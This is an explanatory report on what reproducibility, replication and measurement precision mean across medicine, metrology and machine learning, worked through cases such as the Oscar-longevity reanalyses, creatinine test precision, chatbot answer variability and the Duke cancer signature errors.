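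Clinical researchers routinely pool their trials. Suppose a second hospital repeats Northside's trial, in which visible alerts brought antibiotics forward by 28 minutes with a standard error of 10. The second trial is equally precise but finds a gain of only 15 minutes (p = 0.13). In some fields, Goodman said, people would see a crisis, because one study shows an effect and the other doesn't. The NSF subcommittee likewise said that people commonly call a loss of significance a failure to replicate, but Goodman questioned whether that definition is adequate. Averaging the two trials, as a clinical researcher would, gives a gain of 21.5 minutes, with a standard error of 10/√2, or about 7, and a p-value of about 0.002. The apparently failed replication therefore slightly strengthens the evidence that the alerts save time, although it lowers the best estimate of the saving.

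The standard also depends on how much harm a false claim could do, and Goodman thought it had to be very high where lives are at risk, as in clinical trials. He also mentioned differences in statistical methods and in the complexity of studies and measuring tools. He was still optimistic that people could agree if they first settled what they were repeating (the experiment, the calculation or the adjustments) and let each field keep its own words for it.

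### What a replication is for

The purpose of a replication affects how closely it should follow the original. Goodman borrowed four goals from the statisticians Bayarri and Mayoral, who published them in 2002:

- to reduce random error, by analysing the original and the new data together
- to confirm the conclusion, by seeing whether independent replications lead to a similar one
- to extend the conclusion, by checking whether it survives slight or moderate changes in the conditions
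- to detect bias that the original experiment may have introduced

Goodman added two aims of his own, which overlap with the third. One is to learn about robustness, by which he meant resistance to changes in the experiment or the analysis. The Center for Open Science's definition is narrower and covers only new analyses of the same data. The other is to learn about generalisability, meaning whether the finding holds in untested situations. Goodman admitted that the border between the two is indistinct, because a finding that applied only to the original experiment would hardly be science.

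These goals require different designs. To reduce random error, a second hospital should copy Northside's procedures so that the two sets of data can be combined. To detect bias, it has to change whatever it suspects of causing the bias. If Northside's rule for sepsis misses patients who move to another ward, a hospital that uses the same rule will miss them too, and the two results may agree because they share the same error. The advice to keep studies "as closely matched as possible" therefore suits the first goal but can be wrong for the fourth. Shmueli likewise objects to definitions that offer "a laundry list" of conditions to keep or change, and prefers to start from what the study is meant to generalise to.

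### Do Oscar winners live longer?

Goodman used a case from his own experience as a journal editor. When Julianne Moore won an Academy Award in 2015, she said she had read that winning could add five years to her life. The claim comes from *Survival in Academy Award–Winning Actors and Actresses* (Redelmeier and Singh, 2001), which examined whether high status prolongs life even among successful people. The study compared 235 winners with 887 controls, who had never been nominated but had appeared in the same films as nominees and were of the same sex and a similar age. Life expectancy was 79.7 years for winners and 75.8 for controls, a difference of 3.9 years (p = 0.003). The winners' death rate was 28% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 42%). Winners also had a life expectancy 3.6 years longer than the 527 nominees who never won.

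Sylvestre, Huszti and Hanley (2006), in *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?*, objected that the main analysis treated winners as winners from birth. Performers generally have to be alive to win, so a winner could not have died in the years before the award. Epidemiologists call those years immortal time. Han, Small and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of winning an Oscar Award on survival*, illustrate the problem with two actors who both received their first nomination at 35. Dan Dailey never won and died at 64. Henry Fonda won at 77 and died four months later. The original analysis counted Fonda's 13 extra years as a benefit of winning, although he lived almost all of them before he won.

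Sylvestre and colleagues counted each performer as a non-winner until the day of the award, and compared winners only with people still alive at the same age. To measure the bias from ignoring immortal time, they simulated prizes, which could not have affected anyone's health. Ignoring immortal time still gave the simulated winners a survival advantage of 0.8 years over other nominees and 1.7 years over controls. With the real prizes and the corrected method, winners' death rate was 18% lower than that of nominees, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 4% higher, which includes the possibility of no benefit.

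They also converted this figure into years. If winning made no difference, the 238 winners in their data would have lived an expected total of 5,967.6 years between their awards and the end of 2001. With an 18% lower death rate, the total would be 6,194.2 years, a difference of about one year per winner. This figure is not directly comparable with the original 3.6 years, because it counts only the years up to the end of 2001, while the original covers whole lifetimes. The death rates are a fairer comparison. In the same records, winners' death rate was 23% below that of nominees with the original method and 18% below with the corrected one. The correction therefore reduced the estimated advantage by less than the figures in years suggest, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

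#### The three kinds applied

Methods reproducibility was good but incomplete. The journal had required the data to be released as a condition of publication, which was unusual at the time. Sylvestre and colleagues understood the procedures well enough to repeat them. But by the time they received the data file, in November 2002, it included another year of awards and deaths, and they could not restore the earlier version. When they ran the original analysis on 1,668 performers instead of 1,649, winners outlived controls by 3.7 years rather than 3.9. The near match suggests that the original calculation was sound, but the rerun had the same bias as the original analysis.

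Results reproducibility remains largely untested. According to the summary of Goodman's talk, the 2006 team "repeated" the study, but by the definition he published a year after the talk, it was a reanalysis, because nearly all the performers were the same. Han and colleagues compiled their own data on 260 winners up to 2007, but most were the same people. A fully independent study would need new Oscar winners and several decades for them to grow old. Studying other honours would provide different people but change the question. Han and colleagues cite a study in which Nobel prize winners lived one to two years longer than nominees, and another in which members of the Baseball Hall of Fame lived about five years less after their induction than other players.

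Inferential reproducibility failed in 2006, when Sylvestre and colleagues found no significant survival advantage from success, contrary to what Redelmeier and Singh had concluded in 2001. The numbers differed less than the conclusions did. The 2001 paper already included an analysis that counted winners as controls until their first award, in which winners' death rate was 20% lower, with an interval of 0% to 35%. Goodman, then an associate editor of the journal, and its editor, Harold Sox, wrote in a note published with the reanalysis that they regretted not giving more emphasis to this "more equivocal but probably more correct result".

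In their reply, Redelmeier and Singh reported updated figures from the corrected type of model, neither of them significant, and noted that these overlapped with their earlier results. They defended their main analysis by pointing out that the alternative assumes an Oscar does as much from the age of 63 for Jodie Foster, who first won at 25, as for Judi Dench, who first won at 62. Both sides had much the same data and got similar numbers when they used similar methods, but they disagreed about which method should settle the question.

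Han and colleagues then showed that different numbers can lead to the same conclusion. They argued that the 2006 correction had left a further bias in place, since healthier performers can make more films and so have more chances to win. They assumed instead that, among nominees of the same age and with the same record, health is unrelated to who wins. They estimated a gain of 4.2 years, more than the original paper had found, but the interval was so wide that they too saw no strong evidence of a benefit. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption. If a nominee who was going to live ten years longer anyway had 1.2 times the odds of winning, the estimated gain would become a loss of 1.5 years.

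Goodman and Sox had expected the effect to prove non-significant "when the dust settles", but the question remains open. In *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses*, Redelmeier and Singh (2022) extended their data to 2020 and used a model that accounts for immortal time. They found that winners lived 5.1 years longer than controls, with an interval of 3.0 to 7.2, and that the difference from nominees was also significant. They now caution that the association does not prove that winning causes longer life, and say they only partly adjusted for the better health of frequent performers.

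| Analysis | Extra years for winners compared with nominees (95% interval) | Authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Singh, 2001 | 3.6 (interval not given, p = 0.013) | Success confers a survival advantage |
| Sylvestre and colleagues, 2006 | 1.0 (−0.2 to 2.0), counted only to 2001 | No significant advantage |
| Han and colleagues, 2011 | 4.2 (−0.4 to 8.4), for those who won at their first nomination | No strong evidence of an advantage |
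| Redelmeier and Singh, 2022 | 4.9 (1.9 to 8.3) | Winners live longer, but the cause is unproven |

A reader who compared only the estimates would have grouped the studies wrongly, because estimates of 1.0 and 4.2 years led to much the same conclusion, while estimates of 4.2 and 4.9 years led to different conclusions.

### How well the terms have held up

Plesser matches the three terms to the older vocabularies. Methods reproducibility corresponds to Claerbout's reproducibility and ACM's 2016 replicability. Results reproducibility corresponds to Claerbout's replicability and ACM's 2016 reproducibility. Inferential reproducibility has no counterpart in either vocabulary. People on both sides of the old dispute can therefore use the new terms without adopting the other side's definitions, and the new terms needed no change when ACM swapped its two words in 2020. *Transparent, Open, and Reproducible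 Prevention Science* (2022) also suggests them to help researchers communicate clearly.

Later papers agree more on the labels than on their meanings. They differ most on methods reproducibility, which can mean either that a study could be repeated or that someone has repeated it successfully. The review of mouse research uses the first sense, requiring a description detailed enough for another expert to repeat the experiment, at least in principle. But within days of the original article, Chapman (2016), in *What is reproducibility?*, described methods reproducibility as the ability to repeat an experiment with the same materials and methods "and obtain the same results". *Reproducible image handling and analysis* (2021) requires exactly the same results from the same data and tools. Fanelli, one of the three original authors, also wrote in *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*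 (2019) that reproducible methods give identical results if someone uses the same data.

The choice of reading affects which studies qualify. As with the National Academies' definition, Northside could meet the first reading just by publishing its materials. If an analyst then ran the code and got 0.77 because the published script contained an old version of the sepsis rule, the study would fail under the second reading. Under the first, people could argue about whether the description was ever good enough. Reports are clearer when they use "methods reproducibility" for the description and "computational reproducibility" for a rerun that gives the same numbers, and state whether anyone has tried a rerun.

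The scheme also has no natural place for measurement repeatability. Northside's two lactate readings are not a description of a method, an independent study or a conclusion. Plesser's comparison leaves a blank next to ACM's "repeatability" for this reason. *Quantitative reproducibility analysis for identifying reproducible targets from high-throughput experiments*, which deals with tests that examine many candidate targets at once, classifies earlier work on the agreement of such tests under methods reproducibility. This classification fits poorly, since a laboratory can fully describe a test that gives inconsistent results.

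The scheme also has no category that fits a reanalysis of the same data. If a second method gives Northside an AUC of 0.79, the numbers agree, but this is not results reproducibility because nobody has collected new data. The scheme classes the reanalysis as inferential reproducibility, which concerns the conclusion rather than the numbers. Robustness is the better word for agreement between the numbers. Goodman included it among his goals, but it is not one of the three kinds of reproducibility.

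Inferential reproducibility has been the hardest to define. *Reproducibility of clinical research in critical care* (2018) restricts it to independent analyses of one data set, and the review of mouse research defines it as reaching similar conclusions from the same analysis. Both definitions exclude replications with new patients, whereas the paper on image analysis accepts a new study with different tools and methods. *The analysis of living systems can generate both knowledge and illusions* (2020) observes that researchers are widely adopting ways to improve the reproducibility of methods and results, but that nobody knows how to do the same for inferences.

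Inferential reproducibility depends on the readers as well as the study. If opinion about extrasensory perception shifted, an old experiment could gain or lose inferential reproducibility even though its data hadn't changed. That is a serious defect in a test for studies, but dropping the category would hide disagreement about what results mean, and doctors' conclusions affect patients. Researchers can reduce the problem by agreeing on a rule beforehand. For example, Northside and the second hospital might decide that the model is fit for use only if its AUC is at least 0.75 and it gives no more than six false alerts for every true one. Anyone could then check whether the new results meet the rule, and a doctor who thinks six false alerts per true one is too many could object before the study began.

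## Measuring the repeatability and reproducibility of a test or instrument

Goodman's three terms describe studies. Laboratory scientists use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" in an older, narrower sense, to mean the agreement between measurements of the same thing. Creatinine, for example, is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose a patient at Northside has a creatinine level of 100 micromoles per litre, and a second test gives 110. Before acting on the rise, the doctor needs to know how much two results can differ when the patient's condition hasn't changed.

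### Three sets of conditions

The standard definitions are in OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012). Metrology is the science of measurement, and OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, is one of eight bodies that maintain the vocabulary together. They define precision as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under stated conditions. Scientists usually express it as a standard deviation, the typical distance of a reading from the average. The vocabulary distinguishes three sets of conditions:

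- Under repeatability conditions (entry 2.20), the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place all stay the same, and the readings follow one another within a short time.
- Under intermediate precision conditions (2.22), the procedure and place stay the same, but the readings extend over a longer period. Other things may change, such as the operator, the calibration or the instrument.
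- Under reproducibility conditions (2.24), the places, operators and measuring systems differ. The systems may even use different procedures.

*Precision*, a glossary entry for analytical laboratories, illustrates repeatability, intermediate precision and reproducibility with one material. A laboratory estimates its repeatability by measuring the material repeatedly over an afternoon, and its intermediate precision by spreading the same measurements over six months. Estimating reproducibility requires sending the material to other laboratories, ten in the example. According to the entry, repeatability gives the most optimistic figure because so little changes between measurements, and scientists often misuse "reproducibility" to mean variation within their own laboratory.

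Plesser's widely used history of the terminology contains a similar mistake. Plesser quotes the definition of repeatability conditions correctly, but for reproducibility conditions he gives the definition of intermediate precision conditions, which keeps the place the same. He cites a 2006 text and numbers the two entries 2.21 and 2.23. Each number is one higher than that of the matching entry in the 2012 edition, so he probably copied the entry before the one he wanted. The quotation conflicts with the rest of his article. A chemistry textbook that he quotes just before it illustrates reproducibility with different staff working in different laboratories, and ACM, which borrowed its definitions from metrology, required a different location. The mistake doesn't undermine Plesser's argument that experimental scientists already had a meaning for "reproducibility". But anyone who takes the definition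 from his article could call a laboratory's measurements reproducible when they have only been shown to agree with each other over six months in that same laboratory.

The entry numbers are about to change again. The JCGM, the joint committee behind the vocabulary, decided to put a fourth edition to a vote, according to the minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026). The draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, keeps all three terms and numbers the conditions 3.22, 3.24 and 3.26.

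### How laboratories test a method together

To measure repeatability and reproducibility at once, several laboratories measure the same material. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes the basic experiment in ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, part 2 of a standard known as ISO 5725. The third edition of this part appeared in December 2025. For an invented test of creatinine, the experiment would go as follows:

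1. A panel of experts chooses the laboratories, the materials and the number of readings. Here it picks ten hospital laboratories and three batches of blood serum, with low, medium and high creatinine. Each laboratory will measure each batch twice, which makes 60 readings.
2. One laboratory prepares the samples and sends them out. Every laboratory must receive the same material, or differences between samples would look like differences between laboratories. Blood may have to travel deep-frozen, with instructions for thawing it.
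3. In each laboratory, one operator who normally does this work takes the two readings of a batch in quick succession, on the same equipment and without recalibrating it in between. An operator who remembers the first reading might nudge the second towards it, so the organisers can code the samples to hide which ones belong together.
4. The operators report every reading, along with anything that went wrong. They receive no advice beyond the written method, because the aim is to find out how much results vary in ordinary use. ISO would rather have a reported mistake than an adjusted result.
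5. A statistician looks for laboratories whose own readings scatter unusually widely and for laboratories whose averages lie far from the rest. The statistician then calculates the precision separately for each batch, since it may depend on the concentration.

The final figures may come from fewer than ten sites, because ISO counts each combination of operator, equipment and site as a "laboratory". One hospital with two independent teams and analysers can supply two of the ten. The calculation also leaves out laboratories that the organisers excluded as outliers. Excluding a laboratory is reasonable if it misread the instructions, but if the excluded laboratories also test patients, the published precision is better than what patients actually get.

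### Deriving the variance formula

ISO treats each reading as the sum of three parts:

y = m + B + e

Here y is the reading and m is the average for that material across all laboratories. B is how far one laboratory's readings tend to fall above or below that average, and e is the random error of the single reading. B stays the same for every reading in a laboratory's short series, while e changes each time.

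The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up. Since m is a constant, it contributes nothing. Readings taken in one laboratory vary only through e, whose variance is the repeatability variance. Readings from different laboratories vary through both B and e, so:

reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance

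Suppose the standard deviation for the medium batch is 3 within a laboratory and 4 between laboratories. The reproducibility variance is 3² + 4² = 25, so the reproducibility standard deviation is 5. Adding the standard deviations directly would give 7, which is too large because the random error in a measurement is often in the opposite direction to the laboratory's bias.

The statistician cannot observe the between-laboratory standard deviation of 4 directly, but can estimate it from the averages of the ten laboratories. These averages vary partly because each rests on only two readings. Averaging two readings halves the random variance, from 9 to 4.5. If the variance of the ten averages is 20.5, subtracting 4.5 leaves a between-laboratory variance of 16, and its square root is 4. This estimate is rough because there are only ten laboratories. If the readings follow a normal distribution,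 its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 8.

#### What a difference of 10 means

When the doctor compares two results from the same laboratory series, m and B cancel, leaving only the difference between two random errors. Its variance is 9 + 9 = 18, so its standard deviation is 3 × √2, or about 4.2. About 95% of such differences will be smaller than 1.96 times this, or 8.3, which is called the repeatability limit. If the results come from two laboratories, only m cancels. The standard deviation of the difference is then 5 × √2, or about 7.1, so the reproducibility limit is 13.9. A separate part of the ISO standard covers how to calculate and use both limits.

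A difference of 10 exceeds the repeatability limit but not the reproducibility limit. Within one laboratory's series, random error would produce a difference at least that large in only about 2% of pairs, so the laboratory should look for a cause, such as a mislabelled tube. If two laboratories measured the same blood, 16% of pairs would differ by at least that much.

The doctor is more likely to be comparing two results from Northside's laboratory, taken a month apart. These are intermediate precision conditions, so neither limit applies. In ISO's basic experiment, B includes anything that stayed fixed during a laboratory's short series, such as that day's calibration. If 7 of the 16 units of between-laboratory variance come from things that also change over a month in a single laboratory, the intermediate precision variance is 9 + 7 = 16, the standard deviation is 4, and the limit is 11.1.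 The rise from 100 to 110 is below this limit, so it could be measurement error, even before the doctor allows for the normal day-to-day changes in a healthy person's creatinine.

### Close agreement on a wrong value

The limits show how far results may differ from one another, but not how far they may all be from the true value. In ISO's model, m is the average that the laboratories find, which need not be the true concentration. Suppose all ten laboratories calibrate their analysers with material from one supplier, and the material makes every reading 20 too low. A sample whose true value is 120 then gives results around 100. Because the error is the same in every reading, it cancels out when one result is subtracted from another. The standard deviations are still 3, 4 and 5, and the laboratories cannot detect the error from the 60 readings alone.

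Metrologists therefore distinguish precision from trueness, which is how close the average of a very large number of readings comes to a reference value. OIML defines bias as an estimate of the systematic error, the part of the error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. To estimate this error, the laboratories need a sample whose creatinine level they know from a better method. More readings of the same kind don't help, because averaging nine readings in one laboratory would cut the random variance from 9 to 1 but leave that laboratory's B and the shared error of 20 unchanged.

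The National Academies compare this to archery. Three arrows close together in an outer ring are precise but inaccurate, and someone who sees the arrows but not the target cannot tell that they missed the center. Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos (2022) give a medical example in their chapter *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging*. Many studies have found that the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, is smaller on average in people with Alzheimer's disease. If scans of these patients always contained a defect that distorted the measured volume, the studies would still agree with one another, but their agreement would no longer support the finding.

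### A trained model as an instrument

A model that measures the hippocampus or the width of a tumour on a scan is in effect part of a measuring instrument. Running it twice on the same image shows almost nothing about the repeatability of the measurement. The two answers will normally match exactly, as in a rerun of Northside's finished model, so their standard deviation will be zero. In practice, though, a patient who returns for a check-up gets a new scan, with a slightly different position, more or less movement and different noise in the image.

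The useful test is to scan the patient again. Colliot and colleagues call this test-retest reproducibility and list what researchers can vary: the day, the machine, the settings, and whether the patient has drunk coffee, which affects some measures of brain activity. They use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" as synonyms, so a reader has to check which conditions changed. Two scans on the same machine within an hour test repeatability in the metrological sense, whichever term is used. Retraining the model is a different test because it produces a new instrument.

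Suppose a model measures the width of lung tumours, and 40 patients each have two scans on the same machine on the same day, so the tumours cannot have grown in between. For each patient, the researchers square the difference between the two widths. The average of these squares is 0.5 square millimetres. Each difference contains two random errors, so the repeatability variance is half this average, 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.5 millimetres. Further scans of the same patients on several other machines show that the variation between machines has a standard deviation of 1.2 millimetres. The reproducibility variance is therefore 0.25 + 1.44 = 1.69, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3 millimetres.

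The repeatability limit is then 1.4 millimetres and the reproducibility limit is 3.6 millimetres. If a patient's tumour seems to have grown by 2 millimetres, the growth is probably real if both scans came from the same machine under the same conditions. But if the hospital replaced its scanner between the scans, the change could account for all of the apparent growth, and rerunning the model on the old image would not reveal this.

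Few patients will agree to be scanned on many machines and many days, so Colliot and colleagues suggest studying different sources of variation in different patients, or adding artificial noise and blurring to existing images. Artificial defects are easy to add and control, but they cover only the problems researchers thought of. Colliot and colleagues also recommend separate tests for different groups of patients. People with Parkinson's disease, for example, are more likely to move in the scanner, so a limit based on healthy volunteers may be too narrow for them.

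### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted much of this vocabulary for software that takes measurements from medical images. FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022) defines repeatability as precision under the same conditions over a short time, and reproducibility as precision under different conditions, such as different sites, devices or operators. It has no separate term for intermediate precision, so a manufacturer could vary only the operator within one hospital and report the result as reproducibility.

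The guidance is not binding. It sets no general pass mark because the measurements have too many different uses. FDA recommends that manufacturers define the measurement and the conditions of use, choose a reference standard, and set acceptance criteria suited to the intended use. They then collect the data and compare the results with those criteria. In one example, a tool that measures lesions on magnetic resonance images must have a bias of less than 10% for lesions between 3 and 20 millimetres. The manufacturer can check this with a phantom, an artificial object whose known size provides a true value to compare the measurements with. FDA notes that phantoms are simplifications and may not show how a device performs on patients.

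The FDA wants manufacturers to state a measurement's uncertainty in the same units as the measurement, preferably on the screen next to the result. It expects more thorough testing of fully automated tools, since no expert corrects their output before doctors use it. It also reminds manufacturers that better reproducibility may not mean better accuracy. For example, replacing ten radiologists with one program removes the disagreement among them, but the program may place the edge of every tumour 2 millimetres too far out.

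These recommendations cover quantities such as volumes and widths, but not a program that sorts scans into "cancer" and "no cancer", because FDA does not count a category as a quantitative imaging value. In a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general, FDA proposes that the labelling list the compatible scanners and acceptable scanning protocols, and describe the validation study, including any repeated measurements. It also proposes that manufacturers explain how performance varies across hospitals, types of equipment and groups of patients, and give confidence intervals for their estimates.

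Measuring a device's reproducibility across scanners, in the metrological sense, requires scanning the same patients on each scanner. Performance figures broken down by hospital and equipment are useful, but they do not separate the effect of the scanner from the effect of the patients. If a device detects 90% of tumours on one hospital's scanner and 84% on another's, the second hospital may have patients with smaller tumours.

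### Repeated answers from language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can give different answers to identical input, unlike the tumour model. A language model builds its reply one piece of text at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One early difference can lead to different advice. Many systems have a temperature setting that can reduce or remove this randomness, but small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic can still change a reply when two options are almost equally probable.

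Running the same input through a language model more than once tests its repeatability. Suppose researchers describe a patient with chest pain and ask whether the patient should go to hospital tonight or can wait until morning. They send the same text 100 times, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The model recommends hospital 80 times and waiting 20 times. At these rates, the chance that two runs give the same advice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, so two people who asked the same question would get conflicting advice about one time in three.

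The variance formula does not apply directly to such answers, because "hospital" and "wait" cannot be averaged. ISO's basic experiment covers only measurements on a continuous scale. The draft fourth edition of the metrology vocabulary adds a chapter on properties that are categories rather than amounts, including an entry for the uncertainty of assigning them. The committee's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025. According to JCGM, the workshop's conclusions included the need for AI terms that both metrologists and AI researchers recognise, and the relevance of uncertainty when AI systems classify things.

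#### Random variation or a new version

Companies also replace their models, sometimes under the same product name. If a chatbot recommended hospital in March and waiting in June, the cause could be a new version or the randomness in the model's answers. One answer from each month is not enough to tell which. In the example, two runs of the unchanged model would disagree 32% of the time. If the new version recommended hospital in only 60% of runs, one run of each version would disagree not much more often, 44% of the time.

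Researchers can separate the two causes by running both versions repeatedly. Suppose they send the question 100 times to the new version as well, and it recommends hospital 60 times. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 32 points. Random variation within each version is unlikely to explain this difference. To attribute the difference to the new version, the researchers must keep everything else the same, including the temperature, any hidden instructions that the company adds and any documents the model can search. They also need to record the exact version and collect enough answers from the old one before the company withdraws it.

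Asking a language model one question 200 times provides evidence about only that question, just as taking three readings per mouse does not increase the number of mice. A test of medical advice needs many different cases, with several runs of each. It should also vary the wording, since two patients with the same chest pain will describe it differently. Rewording a case is like scanning the patient again, while resending identical text is like rerunning the tumour model on the old image, except that the language model's answer may change.

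Testers must also compare the answers with a reference, such as the judgement of specialists who have seen the full case. A version that told a patient having a heart attack to wait would have perfect repeatability if it gave that answer in all 100 runs.

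## Checking a result against the original data

Measuring the same patient twice can show whether a laboratory or scanner gives consistent readings, but it can't catch mistakes made once the readings are in a computer, such as dropping the wrong patients or mixing up two columns. An analyst can look for those mistakes, without needing new patients, by rerunning the original analysis to see whether it gives the published numbers. This tests computational reproducibility. The analyst can also test robustness by analysing the same data in another justifiable way to see whether the result holds up.

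### How to rerun an analysis

Suppose an outside analyst wants to rerun the whole of Northside's sepsis study, starting from the hospital's raw records. The work has five steps:

1. Obtain the raw records, a description of every column, and the date on which the hospital extracted the data. Hospitals correct old records, so a later extract may differ.
2. Apply Northside's cleaning rules and count the patients. If the records cover 21,500 stays, and the rules remove 900 stays shorter than six hours and another 600 without a blood test, the count should be 20,000, as published. If it is 20,400, something has already gone wrong, and there is no point in calculating an AUC yet.
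3. Install the same version of the programming language and of every add-on library.
4. Set the published random seed and run the code. The seed determines which 4,000 stays form the test set, but only in combination with the software version. In 2019, version 3.6.0 of the statistical language R changed its method of drawing random samples, so the same script with the same seed can pick different patients in older and newer versions.
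5. Compare every published number with the new one, and trace the cause of each difference.

Peng, Dominici and Zeger set four criteria for reproducible epidemiology in 2006. Researchers must make the analytical data set available. They must also release readable code for the main results, along with the software needed to run it. They must document the data, code and software well enough for others to repeat the analysis and carry out similar ones, and distribute all of these materials through standard channels.

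The analytical data set is the cleaned table at the end of step 2, so a study can meet all four criteria without letting anyone check the cleaning. Being able to check it sometimes matters a great deal. *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Study 329, a drug company's trial of paroxetine for depression in adolescents. The original report presented the drug as safe and effective. Reanalysts who went back to the case report forms, on which the trial's staff had recorded each patient's progress, found that the drug was ineffective and had some serious safety problems.

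The last step also requires deciding how close is close enough. Naudet and colleagues first planned to count any difference of more than 2% as a failure, but they dropped the rule because it was sometimes meaningless. One of the trials they reanalysed, of electrical stimulation for back pain, had reported a difference of 0.01 points on a disability score, and the reanalysis gave −0.49. That is a change of 5,000%, but both figures mean that the treatment made practically no difference. For an AUC, a percentage tolerance can be too lenient. A tolerance of 15% around Northside's 0.80 would run from 0.68 to 0.92, so a mediocre model and an excellent one would count as the same result.

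### Missing rules and missing code

When the authors haven't shared their code, the analyst has to write new code from the published description. Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible variability*, tested how well this works. They chose a study of people with diabetes and chronic lung disease who had started one type of diabetes drug, partly because its authors had described their methods fully. Nine teams, 54 researchers in all, had one day to rebuild the group of patients. All the teams used the same software and the same lists of diagnosis and drug codes, so they only had to turn the eligibility rules into logic. Ostropolets and colleagues then ran every team's version on the same database.

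A reference version, written with the help of the original study's first author, selected 6,196 patients. The teams' versions selected between 2,159 and 63,619. To measure overlap, Ostropolets and colleagues divided the number of patients in both the team's group and the reference group by the number in either. The median overlap was 9.4%, the highest was 35.4%, and one team's group had no patients in common with the reference. Differences in group size greatly reduce this measure, so a group of 63,619 that contained all 6,196 reference patients would still score only 9.7%.

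Much of the trouble came from a rule that patients needed one hospital admission or two outpatient visits "with" both diseases in the year before they started the drug. The teams disagreed about whether both diseases had to appear at the same visit, whether a prescription was enough without a linked visit, and whether the starting day counted. The reference version accepted a single diabetes diagnosis, although the published sentence applies the visit rule to both diseases, so a team that followed the sentence literally would have deviated from the reference. Some of the 52 deviations that Ostropolets and colleagues counted may therefore reflect differences between what the original authors wrote and what they did, which the teams could not have avoided by being more careful. The experiment covered only one study, and the teams had just eight hours, but it is strong evidence that even a detailed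 description can leave out rules that change who is in a study.

Sharing the code helps, though it doesn't remove every error. In *The reliability of replications* (2025), 85 teams tried to recompute the results of a social-science study on immigration and policy preferences. Some received the original code, and others only a description of the methods and results. With the code, 95.7% of results had the same sign as the original and fell on the same side of the significance threshold, compared with 89.3% without it. Fewer results matched to the second decimal place: 76.9% with the code and 48.1% without. The mismatches that remained even with the code came from mistakes and differences in procedure.

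### The Duke cancer signatures

Wrong labels can be harder to notice than missing rules, because the code still runs and gives a plausible answer. The best-known medical case began in 2006, when Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported a way to predict which chemotherapy drugs would help a cancer patient. They started with a standard panel of laboratory-grown cancer cells whose responses to each drug are public. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and the most resistant cells and found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. They used these genes, the drug's "signature", to classify patients' tumours. By 2009, clinical trials were using such signatures to choose patients' treatment.

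Baggerly and Coombes (2009) describe in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* how they checked the method. Several groups at their institution, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, hoped to use it. They had much of the data but no complete account of the analysis, so they worked backwards from the published results to infer what the Duke team had done. They call this "forensic bioinformatics".

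The Duke team had tested its signature for the drug doxorubicin on 122 patient samples, 23 sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. But the data sets it cited as the source contained 94 sensitive and 28 resistant patients, which suggested that somebody had swapped the labels. The file that the team posted online didn't name the cells or genes, so Baggerly and Coombes identified the cells behind the signature by matching all 8,958 rows of numbers to a public table of gene activity. The supposedly sensitive cells included a line whose name is short for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin.

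Only 84 of the 122 patient samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labeled once as sensitive and three times as resistant. In 2008 the Duke team published a correction and replaced the file with a list of 95 samples. Only 80 of those were distinct, and six of the 80 were labeled both sensitive and resistant.

For cisplatin, another drug, the published genes did not separate sensitive cells from resistant ones at all. Baggerly and Coombes then replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data table, and the two groups separated clearly. The gene names had slipped by one row. Once they allowed for this shift, the Duke team's own software recreated the published image exactly and produced 41 of the 45 listed genes. The remaining four were DNA-repair genes, which the Duke team had singled out as a biological reason to believe in the signature. Two of the four could not have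 come from these data, because the chip used to measure gene activity did not include them.

The rerun reproduced the published image exactly, and this match also proved that the published gene list was wrong. A reader who checked only whether the software reproduced the image would have missed the error.

One later study reported an AUC of 0.943 for predicting how breast cancer patients responded to treatment. Baggerly and Coombes's best reconstruction gave 0.348, worse than random scores would give. Swapping the labels turns an AUC into 1 minus that AUC, so a swap alone would have given 0.057. Something else must also have differed, but the documentation was too poor to show what. When Baggerly and Coombes applied the whole method without the errors they had found, its predictions were no better than chance.

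These errors could harm patients. Doctors in a lung cancer trial were then using a signature to choose between cisplatin and pemetrexed, and the labels for pemetrexed were also reversed. Duke ended the trials in 2010. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct by including false data in his work. Baggerly and Coombes had described only simple errors. A reconstruction can show that a label is wrong, but not whether someone changed it on purpose.

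Their own group responded by writing most of its reports as documents that contain the code, much as Claerbout's group had done, and by listing the software versions in each. It also began to label groups in its data files with words such as "sensitive" and "resistant" instead of 0 and 1, because it is easy to forget which number stands for which group.

### How often reruns succeed

For most medical papers, outsiders can't attempt a rerun because they can't get the data and code. *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) combined 105 surveys of more than two million articles. It estimates that between 2016 and 2021, 8% of articles declared that their data were public, but only 2% had data that anyone could download. For code, both figures were below 0.5%. Private requests for data succeeded 0% to 37% of the time, depending on the survey. Some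 institutions do much better. *The rise of open data practices among bioscientists* (2025) examined 555 papers from the University of Edinburgh and found that 39% declared open data and 20% shared code.

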